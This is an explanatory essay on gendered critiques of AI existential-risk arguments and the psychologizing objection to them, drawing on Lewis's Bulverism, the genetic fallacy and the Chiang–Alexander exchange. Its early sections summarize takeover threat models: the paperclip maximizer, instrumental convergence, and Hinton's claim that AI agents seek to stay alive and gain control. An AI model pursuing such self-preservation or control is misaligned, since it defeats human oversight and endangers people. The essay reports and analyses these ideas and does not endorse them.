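# The psychologizing objection to gendered critiques of AI risk arguments

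## What do gendered critiques of AI risk arguments claim?

A gendered critique of AI risk arguments appeals to the gender, or to the gendered ideals and wishes, of the people who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Such critiques have appeared in newspapers, magazines and academic papers since at least 2016. A common reply is the psychologizing objection. To psychologize is to answer a claim by explaining the psychology of the person who makes it. The objection is that explaining why someone believes a claim leaves open whether the claim is true.

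How well the objection works depends on what the critics conclude. A few come close to concluding that the danger from AI is imaginary. Most conclude something else, and some say outright that the danger may be real.

### The argument under attack

The warning concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in almost every intellectual task. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the classic argument to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. The argument goes from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence, and then to lethal misalignment. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that are good at designing AI systems produce better ones, which produce still better ones, until the result surpasses its makers. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals such a system pursues and what people want.

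On this argument, the mismatch is lethal because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Bostrom's example is a machine tasked with making paper clips, which destroys civilisation because that leaves more of the Earth for paper clips. People who tried to switch it off would be obstacles, and the machine is assumed to plan better than they do. Proponents therefore call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

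Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, makes a shorter version of the argument. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton told a Las Vegas conference that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He has put the chance that AI displaces and wipes out humans at 10% to 20%. Pinker (2026), writing as a sceptic in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites the blogger Scott Alexander's higher estimates of one in five to one in three.

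Every link in this chain is a claim about machines. Anyone can dispute it, and many people do, without knowing who put it forward.

### Four conclusions

A critic who starts from the people behind the argument can reach four different conclusions: that the risk is not real, that the proponents' word is poor evidence, that other risks are neglected, or that the proposed remedies are skewed.

These conclusions need different support. To show that the risk is not real, a critic has to refute a step in the argument for it, and facts about Elon Musk's character do not obviously bear on whether a machine with a goal would resist a shutdown. It is easier to cast doubt on the proponents' word, because a reader who cannot judge the technical case has to rely on them, and so has good reason to ask whether they would say the same thing if it were false. A critic who says that other harms are neglected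 has to compare the harms and give some reason to think that attention to one takes attention away from another. This complaint can be right even if the danger of extinction is real. Critics of a proposed remedy usually assume that there is a problem to remedy.

Some critics appeal to gender itself, claiming that men, or people attached to a masculine ideal, see domination where others would not. Others appeal to desires that women can have too, such as a desire for glory or investment. Critics also differ in whom they describe. A claim about Musk needs evidence from his life, while one about a patriarchal culture needs evidence from its books, institutions and history. Even if a claim about the culture is right, it does not settle what motivates any one member.

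Few critics say which of these things they are doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that hardly any scholarly publications set out a systematic case against the existential risk view, so it looks for one in the popular media. Gendered critiques also appear largely in the popular media, mostly in columns written quickly and for effect, so readers have to sort the claims sentence by sentence.

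### Crawford on the apex predator

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, opens her 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* with the warnings by Musk and Bostrom, which had by then attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She calls this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", by which she means sexism, racism and other discrimination in the algorithms that categorise people and choose which advertisements they see.

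Crawford makes the gendered part of her argument in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted. She says that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men, and that for such men the greatest threat may be the arrival of an "apex predator" in the form of an AI. For those who already face marginalisation or bias, she writes, "the threats are here".

Neither of her remarks implies that the risk from AI is unreal. The remark about loud voices describes who is speaking, and someone who believes in the risk can accept it. The remark about the apex predator is an ambiguous conjecture. It may mean that these men fear the predator most, or that they have nothing bigger to fear because biased sentencing and hiring software will not hurt them. On the second reading, the predator could still be real, and the men's mistake is to rank dangers by their own exposure.

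In a tweet advertising her essay, which the account pennmkse reposted, Crawford promised to explain "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator", under the heading of race and gender. The cause could therefore be wealth, race or gender. The passage doesn't separate them, because it compares affluent white men with people who face marginalisation and leaves out everyone who is privileged in one respect but not in another. It is therefore hard to say how far gender is part of the explanation at all.

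She concludes that other risks are neglected. That conclusion depends on whatever evidence there is about discriminatory software and where the money goes, and it would be equally well supported without the sentence about the apex predator.

### Cave on intelligence and rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge argues that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling over others. This history might explain Crawford's observation.

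He begins with Aristotle, who held that reason marks some people out to rule from birth. Aristotle thought that men had more of it than women, and that people who worked with their minds had more than people who worked with their bodies. For most of the next two thousand years, piety and inheritance counted for more. Then European colonisers needed a justification for conquest, and they used the idea that less intelligent people are unfit to govern themselves or their lands. Nineteenth-century scientists tried to measure intelligence by comparing skulls. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", believed that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior. Alfred Binet designed his test of 1905 to find French children who needed special education, but American psychologists active in the eugenics movement adapted it to rank people. They tested 1.75 million army recruits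 during the First World War. Carl Brigham used the results to argue that a "Nordic" race was the most intelligent in America, and later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

Cave then suggests five ways in which this legacy may affect debates about AI, the last of which concerns superintelligence. He writes that in a culture that has long seen the cleverer as natural masters and the less clever as natural slaves, "it is understandable that we fear intelligent machines will enslave us". By "we" he means the West as a whole, and he cites examples from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* to the *Terminator* films. He then uses the same history to explain Crawford's observation about affluent white men. He argues that because this group has for centuries justified its position by its supposed intelligence, its members have "the most to lose" from machines that are more intelligent still. They would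 have to cede their privileges to the machines or give up the ideology on which those privileges rest. People outside the elite "might be less concerned", because self-described superior beings already oppress them.

A background that all Westerners share cannot explain why some of them worry about AI risk and others don't. Their stake in the ranking has to explain it. That explanation predicts who will worry, and surveys can test the prediction.

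Cave says that the history makes the fear "easier to understand", but he never says that the fear is false. Taken literally, the phrase "most to lose" even implies that the fear is warranted, because people can lose their position to superior machines only if such machines arrive. Cave similarly writes that the historic use of the concept of intelligence "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he takes no stance on the science of general intelligence. Since he doesn't infer from the ugly past of intelligence testing that it is bogus, he probably doesn't think that the past of an idea refutes the case about superintelligence either.

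When Cave does reject a claim in this debate, he argues from other evidence. Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in 2014 that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that this seems false, because psychometricians themselves say that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, altruism and much else that people value. His reply does not depend on the fact that four men wrote the article.

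His own conclusions are milder. One is that discussion of AI and employment dwells on professionals such as lawyers and journalists and neglects people who are already marginalised, although much research suggests that they will feel the effects most. He grants that the professionals' worries may be partly legitimate. He also remarks that the people who dominate the discussion largely belong to the group that has benefited from the concept of intelligence, and that it is unsurprising that they promote it uncritically. This is some reason to be cautious about what they say, but it is a much weaker claim than Syed Mustafa Ali makes in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, which treats the discourse of existential risk as part of a strategy for maintaining white hegemony.

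A hoax paper by Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose, hosted by New Discourses, gives an explanation similar to Cave's. It parodies the idea that white men fear AI will subordinate them as they subordinated others, though even the parody treats AI as dangerous.

### Rudra on playing superhero

The New Statesman published Pravina Rudra's *Why are men so scared of robots?* (2023) in the week of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, at which Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, appeared in conversation with Musk. Rudra asks what explains "the fixation of these men in squaring up to AI" and answers that one senses "a desire to play superhero".

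Rudra's evidence is biographical. Sunak talked more about the risks of AI as his poll ratings fell, and he collects lightsabers. Musk said that he bought Twitter to defeat a "zombie apocalypse", and he appeared for ten seconds in *Iron Man 2*. Bostrom published a poem in which his Oxford colleagues are tweedy dons by day and caped heroes by night. These details are thin support for a causal claim, and Rudra herself mentions a more mundane explanation for Sunak's shift, his contact with AI labs that had ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to calculate how to do the most good, and it had come to rank AI among the gravest threats.

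Despite the headline, Rudra's explanation is mainly about desire rather than gender. Geeky men, she writes, "thirst for social recognition unattainable in real life". Plenty of women want recognition too, and a female prime minister with falling ratings would have the same incentive to look for a monster. Gender adds imagery and perhaps the claim that this particular fantasy appeals more to men, which she supports with three male examples and a general remark about geeks.

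Much of her column is about neglected problems. She argues that the play-fighting "acts as a distraction" from automation and from biased software that affects who gets a job and who goes to jail, and that effective altruists have given lower priority to infectious disease and famine. She also faults the remedies, arguing that "even if AI doomerism is legitimate", the summit was toothless because its declaration bound countries only to vague things like cooperation and research, and the main Chinese and American companies seemed unlikely to join a proposed register of large models. None of these criticisms depends on anyone's masculinity. Her point about credibility, that private AI companies might profit from exaggeration, is also about money rather than gender.

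In one sentence, Rudra leans towards concluding that the risk is not real, calling the threat "so theoretical as to be fantasy". Her only support is that Microsoft's president and Meta's chief AI scientist had called the risk overhyped. The superhero story adds no support, because people who want to be heroes can still be responding to a real danger, as some firefighters are.

### Patriarchy's reflection

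Among gendered critiques, *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence* (Kielos-Marçal, 2024) comes closest to denying the danger on grounds of gender. Katrine Kielos-Marçal's key term is projection, which means attributing to others what is in one's own mind. When Musk talks about his fear of AI, she writes, "he is talking about himself". She extends this claim from Musk to "male billionaires like Musk", and then to a "patriarchal imagination" that sees every relationship as one of domination. She calls the AI of our nightmares "the patriarchy describing itself, then screaming in fear of its own reflection". The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar diagnosis in his better-known remark about "alpha-male" psychology.

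If the fear is only a projection, there is nothing real to fear. Kielos-Marçal's own fair summary of the paper-clip story fits poorly with that diagnosis. She notes that the machines in such stories "are not motivated by desire or violence". They follow an abstract principle and destroy us as a by-product, which is unlike conquest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known advocate, sees it similarly. Arc summarises his view as being that a superintelligence without human values would kill everyone "by default", which requires no wish to dominate anybody. Projection might explain a fear of the Terminator, but it does much less to explain a fear of instrumental convergence.

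She could answer that single-minded calculation, blind to wider consequences, is also a masculine ideal, and perhaps it is. The question would then be whether capable AI systems must work that way. She argues that dolphins and mimosa plants show that intelligence takes many forms, so AI may well have a form entirely its own. This argument is about machines and deserves an answer on its merits. One answer is that an alien intelligence is not obviously safe.

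Her remaining claims fit the pattern in Rudra. She argues that talk of fighting the Terminator leads to fewer enforceable rules for existing applications, so present harms are neglected. Her objection to the remedies is more interesting because it relies partly on gender. She argues that a patriarchal imagination offers only two roles, servant and master. AI seen as a servant needs no regulation, and AI seen as a future master probably needs a ban, so neither role helps anyone write rules for the systems in between.

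### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Laura Bates, a British campaigner, published *The New Age of Sexism* in 2025. *The New Age of Sexism Book Review* (2025), from the US National Organization for Women (NOW), says she wants attention to move from robot takeover to the harm that AI has already caused. In an interview with Prospect, *Laura Bates* (2025), she says that 98 per cent of deepfakes (AI-made fake images and videos of real people) are pornographic, and that 99 per cent of those feature women. Yet a 22-page Europol report on deepfakes mentions women once. In this example, the attention goes to the threat to male politicians and to democracy, which she agrees is important.

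This claim about neglect is explicitly about the gender of the victims. Bates's figures do not explain why anyone holds their beliefs, so the psychologizing objection does not apply to them. On a strict definition, this part of her case is not a gendered critique of the risk argument.

In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Andrea Horváthová (2025) examines who speaks in the debate about AI risk. She searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release, found 196 relevant articles and chose five for close reading. All five cite only male sources from the global north, and she concludes that it is crucial to view the debate "through a gendered lens". She acknowledges the limits of using five articles and says that her own position is left-wing and opposed to talk of distant AI futures.

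The finding about whom journalists quote supports a complaint about missing voices. Combined with her observation that most of the articles never question the motives of industry figures, it also supports some caution about taking those figures at their word. It does not single out believers in the risk, because one of the five articles, from the Guardian, rejects the apocalypse as a silly distraction and also quotes only men.

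Attacks on credibility have grown sharper in 2026. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, attributes the extinction warnings of "Tech Bros" to ideologies including transhumanism and effective altruism, which she says promote the "white supremacist and patriarchal worldview" of twentieth-century eugenicists. She also asks why companies that expect extinction do not shut their systems down. This is a reasonable test of a chief executive's sincerity but a poor test of former employees, who have no system to shut down, and Wallens does not distinguish between the two groups. She also asks how the machines would actually kill everyone, which is a question about the argument rather than the people making it.

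It is unclear how much gender adds to this kind of attack. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, attributes extinction warnings to self-importance and the search for investment, and adds that they distract from the damage AI is already doing. That explanation, if correct, would apply to an insider of either sex. Jaffe, in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, writes that the world's richest men "(and they nearly are all men)" are promising machines that outpace human intelligence. Her point is about profiteers, and the parenthetical remark about gender adds little to it.

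Gender has lately become hardest to avoid in discussions of remedies, because Hinton introduced it there. At the Las Vegas conference he proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts", arguing that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. Rogelberg describes this as giving AI the qualities of traditional femininity. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* counters with the journalist Chelsea Conaboy's view that maternal instinct is itself an idea men constructed over decades. A commentator at TechCentral.ie (2026) objects that the divide that matters is one of power, not gender. A reader could accept both criticisms, reject Hinton's proposal, and still think his risk estimate of 10% to 20% is about right.

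## What are Bulverism and the genetic fallacy?

People who defend AI risk arguments against talk of masculinity or superhero fantasies borrow their objection from older disputes that were not about machines. The mistake they object to has several names from those disputes, and not all of them mean the same thing.

### Ezekiel Bulver and his parents

Bulverism is assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining his error, without first refuting him. C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian apologist, coined the term in an essay that Lewisiana, a website of notes on his writings, dates to 1941. He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary man who found his vocation at age five while listening to his parents argue. When his father maintained that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, his mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." In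 the passage, which Worldview Bulletin reprints, the boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

The original case of Bulverism is therefore a gendered critique. The father's claim about triangles is true, since Euclid proved it and anyone can check it with a ruler. His wife may also be right about why he says it, because perhaps only a certain kind of man lectures his family about geometry. But her explanation has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

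Lewis's rule is that one must show that a man is wrong before explaining why he is wrong. He imagines a man who goes through his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking the arithmetic, not by studying the man's psychology. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake. The rule therefore permits plenty of psychological explanation once the error has been shown, and Cave followed it in his reply to Hawking.

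Lewis had Freudians and Marxists in mind. In his examples, as retold in an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, a Freudian attributes people's belief that Elizabeth I was a great queen to a mother-complex, and a Marxist attributes their belief that economic freedom is good to their class. Both treat the thought as "tainted at the source".

Lewis then asks whether the taint affects all thoughts or only some. If it affects all of them, it also affects Freudianism and Marxism, so the accuser cannot criticize other views from an untainted position. If it affects only some, the only way to find out which is to reason about the thoughts themselves, as with the bank balance.

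Gendered critics of AI risk face the same choice. Kielos-Marçal's "patriarchal imagination" belongs to a whole culture, and she grew up in that culture too. Crawford and Cave avoid this problem by saying that affluent white men fear superior machines more than other people do. But a difference between two groups does not show which group is wrong. Affluent white men may fear a threat that doesn't exist, or everyone else may be too busy with more immediate threats to notice a real one.

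But Lewis's argument doesn't apply to a critic who says that everybody's thinking is somewhat distorted, including her own, and asks everyone to be less confident. A critic contradicts herself only if she dismisses her opponents' beliefs completely without discounting her own at all.

### Where a belief comes from

The "genetic" in "genetic fallacy" refers to genesis, not genes. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel usually get the credit for the term. The National Academies memoir *Ernest Nagel* calls their *Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934) the most influential textbook on its subject from the mid-1930s to the mid-1950s. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) more cautiously places the term's introduction "probably in the 1920s or 1930s".

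Klement explains that logicians originally used "genetic fallacy" for a mistake in scientific method, confusing the history of a theory with an analysis of its logical structure. A historian can describe every step by which chemists came to believe in atoms without setting out what the atomic theory implies. Later textbooks widened the term to cover evaluating any belief by its origin, but their definitions differ. Some apply it only to rejecting a belief because of where it came from, while others, including Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, also apply it to endorsing a belief for that reason.

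The wider version is more consistent. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that she would lose the election otherwise. Inferring that the position is wrong would be a fallacy. If she had adopted it even though it hurt her campaign, voters might admire her courage, but inferring that the position is right would be just as fallacious. Similarly, Hinton's departure from Google may suggest that he is sincere, but it does not make his forecast true.

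A claim can have a very bad origin and still be correct. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. Hitler hated smoking and gave money to the research. When other countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up the Nazi connection.

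The genetic fallacy rests on the distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification, which Hans Reichenbach named in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, explains it with Reichenbach's example of a physicist. How the physicist finds a theorem belongs to the context of discovery, which psychologists, sociologists and historians study. How the facts support the theorem, once the physicist presents it to the public, belongs to the context of justification. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as treating items from the context of discovery as if they belonged to the context of justification.

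Ward also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Ronald Giere that the distinction mattered to Reichenbach at that time because it implied that a scientist's being a Jew had no bearing on whether a hypothesis was valid. It therefore left no room for a contrast between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. If Giere is right, a rule that now protects billionaires from remarks about their masculinity began as protection for people whom the Nazis were persecuting. Whom the rule has protected, then or now, is no reason to accept or reject it.

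The cause of a belief can also be a reason to hold it. In an example Ward borrows from Larry Wright, a clunking noise makes a driver believe that the car needs servicing, and the noise also justifies that belief. The mistake is to assume that how someone came to a belief automatically settles whether the belief has support. Some origins do count against a belief, and philosophers call arguments that appeal to them debunking arguments. These arguments try to show that the process that produced the belief does not track the truth.

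### Origins, interests and skipped refutations

Sources disagree on how the genetic fallacy is related to the *ad hominem*, an attack on the person instead of the argument. Klement notes that Irving Copi's logic textbook treats the genetic fallacy as a kind of *ad hominem*. The Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* instead treats the *ad hominem* as a form of the genetic fallacy. Classifying Bulverism under either one adds to the confusion.

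Suppose the head of an AI company warns of human extinction, and a critic replies that the warning is false because the executive got the idea from science fiction. The critic commits the genetic fallacy. Where the belief came from is irrelevant to whether it is true, whether or not the executive has anything to gain.

Another critic replies that he is trying to attract investors, so his argument must be bad. This is the circumstantial *ad hominem*, which appeals to the speaker's interests or situation. He may have reached his belief through years of careful study and still profit from it. If he gives no argument and asks people to trust him, the remark about investors is not a fallacy, because they then need to assess his honesty.

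A critic guilty of Bulverism assumes that a belief is silly and then asks what is wrong with the men who hold it. The critic need not infer anything from a man's history or finances. A better psychological explanation would not fix the mistake, because the critic still needs an argument that the belief is false.

Mrs Bulver's reply to her husband is closer to a circumstantial *ad hominem* than to a *tu quoque*, though even Lewis's admirers can confuse the two. She cites his sex where a circumstantial *ad hominem* would usually cite his interests, and her son then turns her reply into a method. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) calls the reply a *tu quoque*, which means accusing an opponent of the same fault, but she doesn't accuse her husband of any fault that he has found in her.

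Rudra's column is harder to classify. Most of it is diagnosis, but she also cites two technology executives who doubt the danger. Because she offers a refutation, even a weak one, her column is not quite Bulverism.

### Rand's psychologizers

The word "psychologizing" has a separate history. Admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand associate it with her, but English writers used the verb "psychologize" in the nineteenth century, and she meant something different from what the word means in the objection. Rand (1971), in *The Psychology of Psychologizing*, defines the practice as "condemning or excusing specific individuals on the grounds of their psychological problems", without factual evidence or against it. Her examples include the psychiatrists who diagnosed the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater in 1964 without having met him, and the psychologists who made excuses for Sirhan Sirhan, who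 shot Robert Kennedy. She is concerned with whether people deserve blame and says little about whether their beliefs are true, although she does say that one should judge people's statements as what they are and not as clues to a hidden meaning.

Ayn Rand's followers have applied the word "psychologizing" to cases closer to disputes about belief. *Onkar Ghate on Understanding Ayn Rand's Concept of 'Psychologizing'*, published in the Ayn Rand Institute's New Ideal, objects to critics who say she formed her philosophy only because, as a child, she saw the Soviets seize her father's pharmacy. Kielos-Marçal treats Musk's fear of AI in a similar way.

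Rand does not follow her own advice. She says most psychologizers' basic motive is hostility, which she traces to self-doubt and self-condemnation, but she gives no evidence about any individual's inner life. The essay *Psicología y crítica* argues that she herself relapses into psychologizing. Anyone who defends AI risk arguments by attributing gendered critiques to envy or resentment would be doing the same.

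Philosophers now use "psychologize" in roughly the sense the objection requires. Flowerree, in *When to Psychologize?*, discusses explanations of the form "You really believe that because ...", in which the listener sets aside a sincere speaker's reasons and supplies a different cause. Flowerree argues that this risks morally wronging the speaker, because the listener never considers the reasons, even to reject them as bad. Flowerree concludes that we should psychologize only when we are in a position to know that the speaker's stated reasons are not the real ones.

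Flowerree contrasts this dismissive kind with "empathetic imagination", which traces how a person's background led them to the reasons they actually hold. Cave's history of intelligence is close to this milder kind, while Rudra's remark about wanting to play superhero is a fairly clear case of the dismissive kind. Even a justified dismissal would leave open whether the claim is true, because people can argue insincerely for true claims.

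### A gendered critique in numbered premises

Ward tests genetic arguments with the example of an imaginary man, Andy, who has paranoid schizophrenia and claims, chiefly because of his illness, that someone is closely monitoring everything he does. A critic concludes from the cause of Andy's belief that it is false. But people who care about Andy may well be watching him because he is ill, so his illness, if anything, makes the belief more likely to be true.

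A gendered critique of AI risk can take the same form. No critic puts it quite so baldly, but the premises draw on Crawford, Cave and Kielos-Marçal:

1. The people who warn that AI could destroy humanity are mostly affluent men.
2. They believe this chiefly because a masculine ideal of mastery leads them to expect that any superior being will dominate the rest.
3. They would expect this whatever the evidence about AI happened to be.
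4. Therefore, the risk is not real.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without the further premise that beliefs formed in this way are usually false. Klement separates unreliable ways of forming beliefs from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce more false beliefs than true ones. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, yet it gives the right answer about half the time. A belief's source shows that the belief is probably false only if the source is anti-reliable, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. Ward adds that one can always make a genetic argument valid by including the premise that all beliefs with such a cause are false. But that premise will either be false or be one that nobody has any reason to accept.

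There is no obvious reason to think that an expectation of domination is anti-reliable. The history Cave himself recounts includes many people who thought themselves superior and did dominate others. There may even be a parallel with Andy. If men preoccupied with mastery are also building the machines, then premise 2 is a modest reason to worry more about what they build.

Suppose step 4 is changed to conclude that the proponents' word is poor evidence. This follows, because if people would issue a warning whatever the evidence, a listener learns nothing about AI from hearing it. The weak points are now premises 2 and 3, which are claims about what goes on in other people's minds, and Rudra's lightsabers and film cameos do little to support them. The conclusion also does not apply to the people left out by "mostly" in premise 1, or to any argument that a listener can check without trusting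 the person who gives it.

If step 4 is the claim that other risks are neglected, the three premises do nothing to support it. A reader could agree that those risks are neglected and still think premise 2 is absurd. The masculine ideal might explain the neglect, but only after someone has shown that it exists.

The conclusion that the remedies are skewed does not follow from what their proposers are like, since vain people sometimes propose good laws. The critic has to show that the ideal of mastery has influenced the remedy and made it worse. Kielos-Marçal begins to do this with her point about servants and masters, which readers can check against the proposed rules.

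### The charge against feminist philosophy

Feminist philosophers faced this objection decades before columnists began writing about AI. Ward cites Jane Flax as holding that if a belief came from a man embedded in a patriarchal society, that is enough reason to reject it as distorted and unjustified. Other commentators accused the philosopher of science Sandra Harding of a version of the same fallacy.

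Margaret Crouch, writing from within feminist philosophy, grants in *Feminist Philosophy and the Genetic Fallacy* (1991) that some feminist philosophers seem to commit the fallacy when they use the concept of gender, but argues that using the concept need not involve it. As Klement reports it, Crouch thinks their critique might rest on the claim that men sometimes form beliefs through male-biased processes, which usually lead to false beliefs. This claim would supply the missing premise about anti-reliability, so a critic could argue from a speaker's gender without committing the fallacy. But Crouch herself sees serious problems with this argument, and Klement says only that it might work if such bias exists and is anti-reliable. Crouch also finds the concept of gender problematic on other grounds, so her article does not justify gendered critiques in general.

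She defended genetic reasoning more broadly in *A "Limited" Defense of the Genetic Fallacy*, which she cited as an unpublished manuscript in 1991 and published in the journal *Metaphilosophy* in 1993. Klement lists it among the partial defences of genetic reasoning. On a partial defence, a belief's history sometimes bears on its standing, so a critic still has to show that it does in the case at hand.

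Much feminist criticism does not depend on the origins of a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Feminism* describes philosophers who made claims they thought were general, for instance about motivation, but which were more likely to be true of men of their own class. A critic can use a philosopher's social position to decide where to look for a mistake, then check the claim against facts about other people to find out whether there is one.

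In *The Gender Fallacy*, a 1995 talk printed ten years later, the literary scholar William Dowling accuses gender criticism in literary studies of committing the genetic fallacy on a grand scale. His main example is Ellen Pollak's reading of *Eloisa to Abelard*, a poem Alexander Pope wrote in the voice of a woman shut up in a convent and longing for her lover. Pollak finds in it a "voyeuristic male appropriation of female eroticism". Dowling asks what would happen if scholars discovered that Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had written the poem and asked her friend Pope to publish it as his. The poem would then presumably be read as an authentic expression of a woman's feelings, though "not a word of the text has changed".

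Dowling's other case is Diderot's novel *La Religieuse*, which grew out of letters that Diderot and his friends forged in the name of a young nun to lure a marquis back to Paris. The marquis believed the letters, which could mean that the men left no trace of their sex in the writing, but Beatrice Durand concludes that they had "passed", as a cross-dresser passes, and that the nun is a man in a mask. Dowling compares this to the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse's argument that God planted the fossils when he created the world. On this reasoning, a lack of evidence counts as overwhelming evidence. Gendered critics of AI risk could reason the same way. If they take both a machine that wants to conquer us and a machine that kills us without wanting anything as signs of a masculine imagination, then no version of the danger could count against their diagnosis.

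Dowling leaves room for some gender criticism. He says Pollak's reading would make perfect sense if a competent reader who had not been told the author's sex could detect something male in Eloisa's voice. A critic of AI risk arguments would pass this test by finding the assumption of mastery in a step of the argument, and not merely in the man who made it.

Dowling's thought experiment works well for the paper-clip story, whose merit doesn't depend on who tells it, but less well for testimony. He relies on the doctrine, taken from the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, that a poem is "detached from the author at birth". A forecast's credibility, however, depends partly on who makes it. If a newspaper attributed Hinton's estimate of the risk to a passer-by, readers would lose most of their reason to believe it, even though the estimate itself would be the same.

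## How has the charge been used in disputes about AI risk?

Most of the people who have accused each other of psychologizing over AI risk were arguing about capitalism, childhood trauma or money rather than gender. The main exchange about gender is a hoax. The other disputes still bear on gendered critiques, because a writer can often replace capitalism with patriarchy without changing the rest of the explanation.

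### Ted Chiang's devil

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), a BuzzFeed News essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, begins with Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and improves itself until it has covered the Earth's surface with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks that most people find this absurd, and he asks why so many technologists don't. His answer is that they know this behavior from their own companies. Every start-up, he says, aims to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. The strawberry picker also lacks what Chiang calls insight, the capacity to step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea. He thinks that capitalism erodes this capacity in the people who run corporations. He concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

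The essay does not discuss gender. Seven years later, Kielos-Marçal published the same argument but blamed patriarchy, describing it as screaming at its own reflection.

Chiang considers and rejects a cruder explanation, that the warnings are a ploy to distract the public from what technology companies do. If they were, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook ought to be issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg is complacent about AI. So Chiang accepts that the fears are probably genuine. He adds that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", which is true, since sincere people are often wrong. He then moves from whether there is a threat to the technologists themselves, saying the fears reflect their inability to see moderation as a virtue.

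He does offer a reason to doubt them, in a single sentence. He says superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could imagine it in almost any form with equal justification, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves abstruse theorems. If the evidence favours the strawberry picker no more than the genie, something other than evidence must explain why technologists chose the strawberry picker. The refutation therefore comes before the diagnosis, as Lewis asked.

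The refutation is weak, however, because it assumes that the harmless and harmful forms are on an equal footing, which the thesis of instrumental convergence denies. A reader of the blog where Chiang's critic replied made this point using Chiang's example of a mathematician. The reader wrote that if the mathematician cared only about proving theorems and had the power, he would rebuild the atoms of your body as part of his brain to prove better theorems.

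### Alexander's black holes

The critic was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, whose *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts half of what Chiang says. Corporations and superintelligent machines would both be non-human optimizers, systems that push relentlessly towards one goal, so they should resemble each other. Alexander attributes the missing insight to a lack of incentive. Facebook in a sense knows that people value their offline friendships, since it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values without being moved by them.

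Alexander does not think the likeness is a reason to dismiss the machine. He compares Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars, says that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build such a plant.

His main argument, about projection, is that "hunting-for-resemblances" is a known bug in the human brain because it yields a plausible story about any belief. He illustrates this with mock explanations of beliefs that nobody doubts. In these, Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him help science departments suck up the resources that should go to the humanities. Nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because they were living in one, in which Fermi's discovery led to Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, which led to the bomb. Watson and Crick pictured two intertwined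 molecules because they worked closely together.

The parodies work because an observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An ingenious writer can find a likeness between believers and their belief whether or not the belief is true, so finding one is almost no evidence either way.

Alexander adds a case from psychiatry. A patient says she thinks her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself. The therapist is shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Alexander says he has seen more cases like this than he can count and won't assume projection in a patient he doesn't know very well, whereas Chiang attributed it to Silicon Valley as a whole.

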